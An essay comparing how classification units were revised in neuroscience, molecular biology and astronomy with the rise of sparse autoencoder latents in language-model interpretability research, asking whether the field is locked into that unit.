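The neuron doctrine began as a claim about anatomy. In the late nineteenth century, Santiago Ramón y Cajal studied brain tissue with a stain that colours only a few cells at a time, and argued that the nervous system consists of separate cells rather than one continuous net. Later neuroscientists also treated the single neuron as the unit of function, whose activity they had to explain. Their main instrument, the microelectrode, suited this view because it picks up the electrical pulses of one cell. From the late 1950s, researchers used it to describe individual neurons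 by the stimulus that made each one fire most, such as an edge at a particular angle.

Rafael Yuste, in *From the Neuron Doctrine to Neural Networks* (2015), argues that the doctrine reflected these methods. Once neuroscientists could record many neurons at once, they found groups, called ensembles, that were active together. Yuste thinks ensembles can have properties that no single member has, and that they may often be the better unit for explaining behaviour.

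Single-cell recordings couldn't settle the matter, as a small example shows. Suppose a researcher records two neurons on different days, for 100 moments each, under the same conditions, and each neuron is active in 50 of its 100 moments. If the neurons always fire together, they are both active in 50 moments. If they take turns, they are never active together, and if they fire independently, they are both active in about 25. The single-cell recordings could look the same in all three cases, so a laboratory could collect thousands of them without learning whether the two neurons form an ensemble.

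This is good evidence that a method can sustain a unit of analysis, but weaker evidence of lock-in. Neuroscientists had an alternative by 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that groups of cells, which he called assemblies, carry out mental functions. But for decades they couldn't record enough cells at once to test it properly, so the idea doesn't pass the third test, which requires a better alternative in usable form. Neuroscientists who kept to single cells in 1970 may simply have been using the best instrument they had.

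Revision was expensive once the instruments arrived. Laboratories needed new microscopes or electrode arrays and new statistical methods, and they couldn't turn old recordings of separate cells into recordings of ensembles. But they could keep the older findings. Cajal's anatomical claim survived, and a neuron that responds to edges still responds to edges. Yuste wants network models to incorporate what researchers learned from single cells. How far ensembles should replace neurons as the unit of function is still an open question.

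Artificial networks have never had this limitation. Software can record every neuron in a layer during the same run, so researchers who study neurons one at a time do so by choice or because the joint pattern is hard to interpret. A biological neuron is a cell that exists whatever unit neuroscientists prefer, whereas an SAE latent exists only because somebody trained a dictionary. If researchers abandoned latents, the old findings would have no natural objects to describe.

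### Molecular biology: a vocabulary that changes and a habit that doesn't

Biologists who study yeast, flies and mice often work on related genes but used to describe them in different words. The Gene Ontology, founded in 1999, gives them a common vocabulary for what genes' products do and where in the cell they do it. Each term has a definition and links such as "is a" and "part of" to other terms. Leonelli (2012), in *Classificatory Theory in Data-Intensive Science*, describes how the curators who maintain it search publications for data about a phenomenon and attach those data to the matching term. A biologist can then search a database for the term and retrieve results from many laboratories and species.

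The databases depend on the Gene Ontology's terms, so a mistake in the terms can spread. *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli and colleagues, 2011) collects examples of curators correcting the ontology and sorts them by what prompted the change.

| Reason for the change | Example |
|---|---|
| A contradiction within the ontology | Curators had filed all serotonin release under signalling by neurons, but other cells release serotonin during inflammation. |
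| A wider scope | Curators had placed certain enzymes inside mitochondria, which bacteria don't have. |
| Different usage between fields | Animal biologists used "gametogenesis" for the making of sex cells, and plant biologists used it for the growth of the plant stage that makes them. |
| A new discovery | Curators removed "eukaryotic" from the definition of the cytoskeleton after biologists found one in bacteria. |
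| A need for new kinds of link | Curators introduced "has part" because "part of" led to false conclusions about some molecular complexes. |

The revision of "immune response" was one of the larger ones. The early ontology covered immune responses only in higher vertebrates and placed the defences of plants and insects elsewhere. It also treated "immune response" and "defense response" as synonyms. But some immune responses aren't defences, such as those that prevent reactions to harmless substances in food. Biologists brought such cases to a meeting in November 2005. The curators then separated the two terms but kept them under a common ancestor, and they grouped the immune responses of different organisms together. They completed the overhaul of the immune terms in September 2006.

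Changing the links is harder because it can affect the whole ontology. Curators had recorded a small complex called U5 as part of both the major and the minor spliceosome, two molecular machines that edit RNA. Baker's yeast has U5 but no minor spliceosome, so the links wrongly implied that some yeast genes belonged to one. The curators added new terms for the spliceosomes and reversed the link, so that a spliceosome "has part" U5. The new link doesn't imply that every U5 complex is part of both.

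These examples show that a widely used classification can change, but they may make the process look better than it is, because the curators volunteered the cases and picked ones they found interesting. Leonelli and colleagues admit that even well-defined changes are slow, since a curator has to understand both the biology and the structure of the ontology.

In *Measuring the Evolution of Ontology Complexity* (2013), Olivier Dameron, Charles Bettembourg and Nolwenn Le Meur compared sixty monthly releases of the Gene Ontology, from January 2008 to December 2012, so their measurements don't rely on curators' recollections. All three branches of the ontology gained terms and links, but the structure of each changed differently. The branch for biological processes became more densely connected, for instance, while the one for parts of the cell became slightly less so. Late in 2012, curators added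 many links at the middle levels of two branches. Revision was therefore continuous and sometimes substantial, but the study doesn't show whether it made the ontology more accurate.

Throughout these revisions, curators redefined terms and moved them around but kept the same framework of describing gene products by function, process and location. The equivalent in interpretability would be relabelling or regrouping latents, which is much easier than replacing latents with some other unit.

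A flexible vocabulary also has little effect on what people choose to study. In *Too Many Roads Not Taken* (2011), Aled Edwards and colleagues examined research on several families of human proteins and reported that about three quarters of protein research still concerned the 10% of proteins that biologists knew before they mapped the human genome. By then, biologists had had a nearly complete list of the rest for a decade, and curators could create terms for them.

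Edwards and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that biologists kept to this habit because they had found the most important proteins first. Genetic studies had since linked many neglected proteins to disease, and research followed the available tools. Among nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that switch genes on and off, scientists concentrated on those that had a good chemical probe, a small molecule that acts selectively on one protein. This pattern fits David's idea of technical interrelatedness, since a probe makes a protein easier to study, and further studies make new tools for it worth developing. Some of the causation could run the other way, because chemists are more likely to make probes for proteins that already look important. Cautious funding and peer review probably also contributed.

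Chemists usually have to develop a probe for each protein separately, whereas training one SAE produces thousands of latents together. Researchers therefore have less reason to concentrate on a few latents within a dictionary. But they may well concentrate on models that already have published dictionaries, much as biologists concentrated on proteins that had probes.

### Astronomy: the letters that outlived their order

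Astronomers can spread a star's light into a spectrum, where dark lines mark the colours absorbed by atoms in the star's outer layers. In the 1880s, the Harvard College Observatory began photographing large numbers of spectra on glass plates. Williamina Fleming sorted more than 10,000 stars into lettered classes for a catalogue published in 1890. Broadly, class A had the strongest hydrogen lines, and classes later in the alphabet had weaker ones.

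Her colleague Annie Jump Cannon found that this order put very different spectra next to each other. In 1901 she published a version that dropped many of the letters and rearranged the main ones as O, B, A, F, G, K and M. In her order, the lines of other elements also changed gradually from one class to the next. Cannon later classified about 225,000 stars for the Henry Draper Catalogue, and in 1922 astronomers adopted her system internationally. They came to use the letters in catalogues, teaching and statistical studies of stars.

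Astronomers already suspected that the sequence was related to temperature, but they didn't know how much of it reflected differences in what stars are made of. Cecilia Payne worked this out in her doctoral thesis, *Stellar Atmospheres* (1925), using the physicist Meghnad Saha's theory of how heat strips electrons from atoms.

Hydrogen shows why temperature matters so much. An atom can produce hydrogen's visible lines only if its electron is already in the second energy level, 10.2 electronvolts above the lowest. For atoms that still have their electron, the number in the second level divided by the number in the lowest is

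4 × exp(−10.2 / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is a constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. At 5,800 kelvin, about the temperature of the Sun's surface, the ratio is about 5.5 in a billion. At 10,000 kelvin it is about 29 in a million, or more than 5,000 times as high. In much hotter stars, most hydrogen atoms lose their electron altogether, so the lines weaken again. Class A stars have the strongest hydrogen lines because they are at the right temperature, and they don't need to contain more hydrogen than other stars. That is why A belongs near the hot end of the sequence but not at the very end.

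Payne's work thus gave the letters a new meaning without requiring anyone to reclassify the stars. Cannon had assigned each class from the appearance of the spectrum, which was the same whatever caused it, so an A star in the 1924 catalogue was still an A star after 1925. Keeping the classes also meant keeping a sequence that students have to memorize because it isn't alphabetical, and some misleading vocabulary. Astronomers still call hot stars "early" and cool ones "late", after an abandoned theory that stars move along the sequence as they age.

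Astronomers did resist Payne's conclusion about what stars are made of. Her calculations implied that stars consist overwhelmingly of hydrogen and helium, but most astronomers believed that their composition resembled the Earth's. Henry Norris Russell, the leading American authority, persuaded her to describe the result as almost certainly not real, then reached her original conclusion by other means in 1929. Nobody had to rebuild a catalogue to accept it. The delay came from the prevailing theory and Russell's authority, so slow acceptance of a new idea isn't by itself a sign that adopting it would take much rework.

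SAE labels are less durable than spectral classes. Any astronomer can look at a star's spectrum and see whether the hydrogen lines are strong, but if researchers discard an SAE's dictionary, the labels on its latents no longer describe anything they can measure.

### What made revision cheap or dear

Paid staff made a large difference. Cannon worked on stellar spectra for decades, and the Gene Ontology employs curators to keep its terms up to date. When an institution pays for revision, it partly solves the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to go first. Users still have to adapt, but they don't have to do the reclassifying themselves without reward. Nobody had a comparable job in protein research, where each laboratory that took up a neglected protein had to make tools for it at its own expense.

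Dated versions are of limited help. Both the Gene Ontology and the DSM have them, so a reader can find out which definitions a study used, but the two differ mainly in how often they are revised. A monthly release can correct one term at a time, while a manual that changes every 15 years makes many disputed changes at once, and clinicians, insurers and researchers all have to prepare for them. But frequent small revisions may never add up to a new set of units, which is the problem described by Kendler's box canyon.

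Old data are much easier to reuse if researchers keep the original observations as well as the categories. For example, if a clinic interviews 1,000 people about nine symptoms of depression and keeps every answer, a researcher can later apply a new diagnostic rule to all of them in an afternoon. The new rule might require four symptoms, give some symptoms extra weight or replace the diagnosis with a score. If the clinic kept only "depressed" or "not depressed", the researcher would have to repeat the interviews. Even the full answers can't show who had a tenth symptom that nobody asked about. Harvard's glass plates were closer to a complete record, because they showed the whole photographed spectrum and not only the lines that Fleming had used. The Gene Ontology's curators record which experiment and organism each result came from. Leonelli explains that this lets a biologist who doubts a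 claim go back to the evidence.

How much theory a label contains also matters. "Strong hydrogen lines" remained true under Payne's theory, but a diagnosis of a distinct disease becomes false if there is no such disease. Psychiatrists could have used the DSM's checklists more as Cannon used her letters, as descriptions that are useful until someone explains them. Kendler complains that psychiatrists instead came to treat the criteria as the disorder itself.

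Financial and legal ties can make a classification hard to revise even when the science is clear. A change in a DSM definition can affect whether a drug has an approved use and whether an insurer covers a patient, so people with no stake in the scientific question have good reason to resist it. RDoC suggests that these ties can be loosened one at a time. NIMH changed what it would fund without waiting for insurers or clinicians, although so far research has changed only partly and clinical practice hardly at all.

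The successful revisions in astronomy and molecular biology mostly reclassified the same objects. Cannon and Payne still classified whole stars, and the Gene Ontology's curators still described gene products. Neuroscientists began to change the kind of unit they studied, which required collecting new data with new instruments. Replacing SAE latents with a different unit would be this more demanding kind of change, so the easier revisions in astronomy and molecular biology are a doubtful guide to how much work it would take.

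Neural networks, however, can be measured again at will. A researcher who has a network's weights and the original text can run the text again and recover essentially the same activations, in every layer at once, or change one word or activation and see what happens. Researchers who abandon their latents can therefore still get back everything they originally measured. Psychiatrists and neuroscientists could not, because nobody can go back to 1985 to interview the patients a study turned away, or record the neighbours of a neuron in an animal that died decades ago.

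This advantage applies fully only to models whose weights a researcher can obtain, and a company may withdraw a closed model before outsiders have finished studying it. Running the network again also doesn't replace whatever people have built on the old units. The effort needed to replace it depends on how much of the field's research refers to latents rather than directly to the network.

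## From neurons to sparse autoencoders, 2020 to 2024

In 2020, researchers who wanted to explain a network part by part usually started with its neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, the weights between features form "circuits" that people can understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They already defined a feature as a direction in activation space, but most of the features they described were single neurons.

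They checked these claims on a few neurons at a time. For neurons that seemed to detect curves, they generated images that activated a neuron strongly and looked at the photographs that did the same. They rotated those photographs to see whether the neuron for the next angle activated instead. They also set weights by hand to build a replacement, which behaved much like the original. They held that a claim about a circuit should be falsifiable, for instance by testing its prediction of what happens when somebody edits the weights.

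Some neurons were much harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected cars cleanly, but the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition. By their account, researchers didn't yet agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results, so the field had no ontology to be locked into.

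### Reasons to leave the neuron

Superposition was one reason to stop treating neurons as the unit of analysis, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that it can happen. They also gave a reason that applies to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. A layer of neurons treats each number separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, and this makes the individual numbers special. The residual stream has no such step, so one can mix its numbers together and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behavior.

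Suppose the residual stream holds (3, 1) and a later layer reads it with the weights (2, 4). The result is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. If the model instead stores the sum and difference of the two numbers, (4, 2), and the weights change to (3, −1), the result is 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10 again. The two versions give the same result for every other pair of numbers too, so there is no particular reason to expect the first number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

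Anthropic, where most of Elhage's team worked, saw two main options. It could train networks without superposition, keeping the neuron as the unit of analysis, or accept superposition and look for the hidden directions after training. Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic spent a long time on the first option but gave it up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time.

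They explain why using a single neuron that is either on or off. In their example, there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network gets A right but has to guess among three words for the other kinds, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings. The argument depends on the loss that developers use for language models and doesn't hold for every kind of network. Because it does hold for language models, Anthropic looked for directions in the space of neuron activations instead of single neurons.

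### The first sparse autoencoders

In December 2022, three months after Elhage's paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published the first report on using SAEs for this purpose, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions and checked whether an SAE could recover those directions.

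To score the SAE, the team matched each true direction with the closest latent and averaged the cosines of the angles between the pairs. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the latents are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the best matches score 0.8 and 1, and the average is 0.9. The team was slightly surprised that the SAE recovered almost all the true directions over a wide range of sparsity penalties, and even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

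A real language model has no known list of true features to check a dictionary against, so Conjecture compared dictionaries with one another. The team reasoned that two large enough dictionaries should agree, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. They did agree on the artificial data. On a small six-layer language model, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different latents, and the team could not tell whether it had found the true features. One possible reason it listed was that language models might not have consistent true features.

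### The two papers of 2023

Two teams took up the method and published within weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. (Some later papers cite this work as Huben and colleagues, after the order of names in the 2024 conference version.)

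The paper's main measure was an automated interpretability score. GPT-4 wrote a label for each latent based on example texts. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict how active the latent would be on other texts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The latents scored higher on average than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and two older statistical methods. But the scores were modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latents' advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

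Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's behavior. They took sentences in which one person gives something to another, changed the recipient's name, and counted how many latents they had to copy from the changed sentence before the model predicted the new name. They needed fewer latents than principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most.

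Two of their results fit the superposition hypothesis less well. Dictionaries with fewer latents than activation dimensions were still more interpretable than the alternatives, so the gain did not depend on having more latents than dimensions. And when they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy changed smoothly, with no bend that would indicate a correct setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single right way to decompose the activations.

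Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose a simpler target, a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and trained their SAEs on eight billion activations from those neurons. They looked for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory, so they combined their own reading of the latents with reconstruction error, experiments on toy models, and counts of how often each latent was active.

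"Towards Monosemanticity" aimed to describe when a latent is active and what it does to the output. One latent, for example, responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which this latent was active, and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron had the same function. SAEs run on a copy of the model with shuffled weights gave results that were hard to interpret, apart from latents for single words or symbols. This suggests that the more complex latents in the original model reflected something it had learned.

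They also wanted the latents together to account for much of what the layer does, and put this at 79% for the 4,096-latent dictionary they studied most. If deleting the layer raised the model's loss by 1, replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. They warned against taking this figure too literally, because they expected each further gain to need many more latents.

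Anthropic's dictionaries of different sizes also differed in their features. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, and the next size up had three. Conjecture had taken such differences as a sign that it might not have found the true features. Bricken and colleagues called the pattern feature splitting and hypothesized that larger dictionaries show the same underlying features in finer detail. They had some grounds for optimism, since they found a very similar Arabic latent in a second network trained from a different random start. Still, interpreting the differences as feature splitting made it possible to continue without first establishing which dictionary, if any, was the right one. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

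Sharkey, who also supervised the work by Cunningham's team, was more openly doubtful. In a later review of the Conjecture report, he expected SAEs to remain a central method but thought they probably don't learn the features that matter most to the network's function. He wrote that the directions they find don't necessarily reflect "the network's ontology".

### Larger dictionaries and better designs

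Within a year, researchers went from toy models to commercial ones. In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with a dictionary of 34 million latents for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of these were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which left about 12 million in use. Anthropic also let the public talk to a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, and it mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. In June, OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, with only 7% dead.

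Much of the technical work went into replacing the sparsity penalty, which makes an SAE underestimate how strongly a latent is active. A comment on the Conjecture report gives the example of a single latent that has to reproduce the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the latent's value, the correct value of 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, while 1.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so the SAE learns to output 1.5.

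Newer designs limit how many latents are active without shrinking their values. OpenAI used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. BatchTopK applies a single limit to a whole batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

| Design | Kept on the first input | Kept on the second input |
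|---|---|---|
| TopK, two per input | 5, 4 | 2, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK, two per input on average | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

TopK drops the 3 and keeps the 0.4, so it loses accuracy without making the description any shorter. The other two avoid this.

Researchers compared these designs mainly by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and preferred designs with less error for the same number. OpenAI also tried other measures, such as whether a dictionary contained latents for properties that people already expected to find. In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs up and to study how they work. The team described the number of active latents and the share of the model's loss recovered as metrics that take little compute, and acknowledged that language models offer no ground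 truth to check against.

An experiment by the same team shows one weakness of the plot. The researchers discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and worked out the best sparse description of each input from the dictionary alone. Dictionaries trained with many active latents were better than those trained with few, even when both were limited to a few latents per input. So an SAE's position on the plot depends partly on its encoder, and the sparser SAE may have the worse dictionary.

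The larger weakness is that the plot only compares SAEs. It can't include a method that doesn't describe activations as sums of a few latents, however well that method explains the network. Two of BatchTopK's three designers, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, also led the 2025 paper which argued that SAEs don't find canonical units, so the people who improved SAEs could see this problem too.

### What else was available

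Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the readings are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Like an SAE, it needs no labels. Cunningham and colleagues found it the best of the alternatives they tried, and about as good as their SAEs in the second-to-last layer. The comparison wasn't quite even, because ICA was slow to converge, so they used about 4 million activations from the residual stream for it and 5 to 50 million for the SAEs. They also left ICA out of the test with the changed names. In its standard form, ICA can't find more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is a disadvantage if superposition is common. But small SAE dictionaries were also interpretable, so it isn't obvious how much this limit affected the scores.

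Other methods for learning a sparse dictionary had existed since the 1990s, and Bricken and colleagues tried several before settling on SAEs. They chose SAEs partly because they scale easily to billions of activations. They also worried that the classic methods were too powerful and might recover features that the network itself could not extract. An SAE's encoder does roughly what one layer of the network does, so the network can probably extract whatever the encoder can. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on what networks can do rather than on a measured comparison.

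To build a supervised probe, by contrast, a researcher collects texts that do and don't have some property, such as being in French, and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. The classifier's weights give a direction for that property. Researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for, so a set of probes can't serve as a list of everything in the network. For a property they can already name, however, a probe serves much the same purpose as a latent. Cunningham's comparison did not include probes, and Anthropic's main comparison was with neurons.

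Researchers could also learn a causal subspace, meaning a small set of directions chosen for their effect on the model's behaviour. They start with a hypothesis, such as that the model represents which country a city is in. Then they search for directions such that copying the activation along them from a text about Paris to one about Tokyo makes the model place Tokyo in France and changes nothing else. In early 2024 Jing Huang and colleagues compared such subspaces with SAEs on a benchmark called RAVEL, and the subspaces did better. The subspaces had an advantage, because they had been fitted to the kind of task the benchmark tested. Even so, by the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their largest dictionaries, there was already evidence that SAEs were not the best choice for every purpose.

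### Why the SAE became the standard

The simplest explanation is that researchers adopted SAEs on their merits. SAEs gave more interpretable parts than neurons did, needed no labels, and could handle very large models. Each rival lacked at least one of these advantages. There is good evidence that this is why researchers left neurons. The evidence that it is why they chose SAEs over everything else is weaker, because the test of ICA was uneven and there were few comparisons with supervised methods.

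Fujimura's study of cancer research suggests a second explanation, that superposition and SAEs formed a similar package of theory and technique, which made it easy to start a project. Training an SAE also took little compute. Cunningham and colleagues could do it in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and they published their code. Within ten months of Conjecture's report, people on the same forums had posted replications on toy data and small language models, and had begun to apply the method to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. This would probably have taken much longer if each group had needed to develop its own approach.

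Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the popularity of sparse autoencoders to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and to the large number of young researchers he mentored. Some critics on AI safety forums go further and blame the field's deference to a few admired figures, above all Chris Olah.

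Garriga-Alonso's history is useful but needs checking. He dates the invention of SAEs for this purpose to 2023 and places Cunningham's team at Conjecture. But Conjecture's report appeared in 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues listed their affiliations as EleutherAI, Apollo Research, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. He also writes that he didn't follow the excitement at its peak in 2024, so he formed his view of Nanda's influence from some distance. That view is still plausible, because Cunningham thanked MATS for its help, so mentoring played a part in one of the two founding papers.

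The timing partly separates these explanations. Mentoring could have spread SAEs after 2023, but it doesn't explain why Conjecture tried them in 2022 or why Anthropic dropped the classic methods. Olah's standing is harder to rule out as an early cause, because Conjecture started from Anthropic's work on superposition. But Conjecture would probably have done the same if it had found the work convincing, whatever Olah's standing.

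It is nearly impossible to tell whether researchers took up SAEs because the package was convenient or because their mentors influenced them, since mentors need projects that a beginner can finish in a few months, and SAEs provided them. Separating the two effects would require comparing researchers who had the same tools but different mentors, or none. If researchers outside the mentoring programmes took up SAEs just as quickly, mentoring can't have mattered much.

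### Increasing rewards, and a choice that was probably not an accident

Each group that used SAEs made them somewhat more worthwhile for the next group. Logan Riggs Smith, a co-author of Cunningham's paper, noticed that Conjecture had divided its sparsity penalty by the size of the dictionary, which made good settings harder to find. Anthropic published monthly updates with advice on training, and Google DeepMind's team tested the advice and reported the results. The team found that "ghost grads", Anthropic's new method for reviving dead latents, did worse than the older method of resetting them, and then fixed ghost grads so that the two methods did about equally well. Later groups could also use shared software and published dictionaries.

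To meet the first test for lock-in, such gains must also be large relative to the differences in merit, and there is little evidence that they were. Google DeepMind's team tried some of the recommendations in Anthropic's February 2024 update and adopted one, a setting that sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. In 2023, a researcher who had spent an hour training an SAE had very little to lose by trying something else. SAEs therefore offered the kind of gains the test requires, but the gains from earlier adoption were probably still small when researchers first chose SAEs.

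The second test is whether small events could have led to another choice. For SAEs themselves, the answer is probably no. Sharkey, who has the best claim to have started the trend, estimated in his review that Conjecture's report brought the research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. If he is right, the trend didn't depend much on him. The two papers of 2023 are weaker evidence because they weren't fully independent. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on Conjecture's report, and his team described its own method as similar. Once researchers believed that networks represent many sparse features in fewer dimensions, a sparse dictionary was the obvious tool, and neuroscientists had used such dictionaries for decades.

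Chance could have played a larger role in the earlier choice to treat a feature as a single direction. Elhage and colleagues built their toy networks around single-direction features and discussed features with several dimensions in an appendix. If an equally clear and well-timed paper had focused on multidimensional features, researchers might have developed a tool that looks for planes or curves, and today's feature libraries might list those instead of directions.

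## Feature libraries, circuit tracing and benchmarks, 2024 to 2025: what each takes for granted

In 2023, a researcher who wanted to work with SAE latents usually had to train the SAE first. By the end of 2025, anyone could download SAEs for every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters, look up labels for latents on a website, and generate a diagram of the latents that contributed to a model's answer. Some of these tools work only with a sparse dictionary, some work with any set of directions in activation space, and the rest would work with almost any unit. Researchers who gave up latents would have to rebuild only the tools that depend on them.

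### Two libraries and their price

In each layer of a language model, attention copies information from earlier words to later ones, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each word separately. Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 in five sizes, each with a pretrained version and a chat version. It describes SAEs for three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also describes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but read an MLP's input and predict its output, again as a sum of a few dictionary entries.

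According to Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. If each activation has 5,000 two-byte numbers, storing activations for a billion tokens takes 10 terabytes at one place in the model, and 1.8 petabytes at three places in each of 60 layers.

More people can carry out smaller projects. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimated how long it would take to train one set of transcoders spanning all layers of a Gemma 2 model on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor. Training would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,844 hours, or more than five months, for the 9-billion-parameter model. These figures cover one successful run and exclude the failed attempts before it.

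McDougall and colleagues note that a full set of good SAEs costs much more than a probe or a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to an activation to change a model's behaviour. But the free library makes latents for Gemma 3 easier to obtain than a probe for everyone outside Google DeepMind, because they can download the latents but still need some labelled examples for a probe. A new kind of unit would have to be developed and trained. A researcher with a small budget may therefore choose latents even if a different unit would suit the question better.

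The second library also gives better evidence of increasing rewards than anything from 2023. McDougall and colleagues say they built it in response to a surge of work with SAEs and were encouraged by other people's research with the first library. So early use led to a much larger investment in the same kind of unit. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, will switch its exercises from the old library to the new one. Students will then learn interpretability on these dictionaries, much as typists learned on Remington's keyboard.

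Both libraries assume that a sparse dictionary is worth having, but not that only one dictionary is correct. Google DeepMind trained residual-stream SAEs on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, and several levels of sparsity at each size. It also released some dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point, so users can check whether two training runs find the same latents. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

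The download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents and the medium sparsity setting, and most people will probably follow that advice. It is reasonable as advice about convenience, but if hundreds of projects follow it, their findings will all refer to the same few dictionaries, and agreement between the projects will be little evidence that those dictionaries are right.

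Google DeepMind published the trained weights of its dictionaries, which are useful only to people who want latents. Stored activations would be useful for testing any unit of analysis, but without them a team with a different unit has to run Gemma 3 again to collect its own.

### Loading a dictionary by name

SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading SAEs, can download one in three or four lines of Python, as an example on Google's page shows. The user supplies a release name, `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, and an SAE name, `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`. Together these specify an SAE for the residual stream at layer 12 of the 4-billion-parameter chat model, with 16,000 latents, of which roughly 10 to 20 are active at a time. The program returns an object that converts activations into latents and back.

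The names reflect the assumption that a unit belongs to one layer and comes from a list of fixed length, with only a few entries active at once. A unit made from a piece of the network's weights might extend over several layers, and it would need a different loader. Writing that loader is a small job compared with training the dictionaries, so SAELens adds little to the work of changing units. It mainly makes it convenient to keep the current ones, because someone who can load a dictionary in a minute has less reason to look for alternatives.

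### What an address refers to

Neuronpedia, the public website with a page for each latent, began with neurons. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he created it in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Players of a game on the site submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game to support researchers more generally, and the site became best known for SAE latents. By March 2025 it covered 11 models and held more than 60 million latents and other units, with over 50 million explanations.

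The site's history shows that at least one shared tool survived a change of unit. A basic page shows texts, a number for how active the unit is on each word, and a short label. Neurons and latents both have such a number, so the same kind of page works for both, and it would also work for a probe. It would suit a plane or a curve less well, since a single number can't specify where on the plane an activation lies. The software isn't fixed either. Lin writes that the database's structure was changing significantly from week to week in early 2025.

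Some later additions assume more. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes an automatic labeller that also uses the output words a latent promotes. For one latent, the older method produced a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one produced "cities". Listing promoted words requires knowing which direction the unit adds to the residual stream, so the new labels are available only for units with their own direction. The "cities" example also shows that a label can change greatly while the latent stays the same.

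A latent's address consists of its model, source and index. The "cities" latent has index 5943 in the source `21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k`, the 16,000-latent transcoder for layer 21 of Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model. Latent 11060 of the same transcoder is labelled "sounds".

The index has no meaning outside that dictionary. Swapping latents 5943 and 11060, along with their learned parameters, leaves every output the same, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So nothing in training favors putting "cities" at 5943 again. A retrained transcoder might have it at 212, might have separate latents for European and American cities, or might have nothing similar.

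Links, labels and saved diagrams that use the old index then refer to the wrong thing. A program that amplifies latent 5943 still runs without an error, since the new dictionary also has a latent 5943, but it may now amplify a feature related to chemistry. Neurons don't have this problem because the model's weights fix their numbering, so neuron 5943 is the same for everyone who downloads the model.

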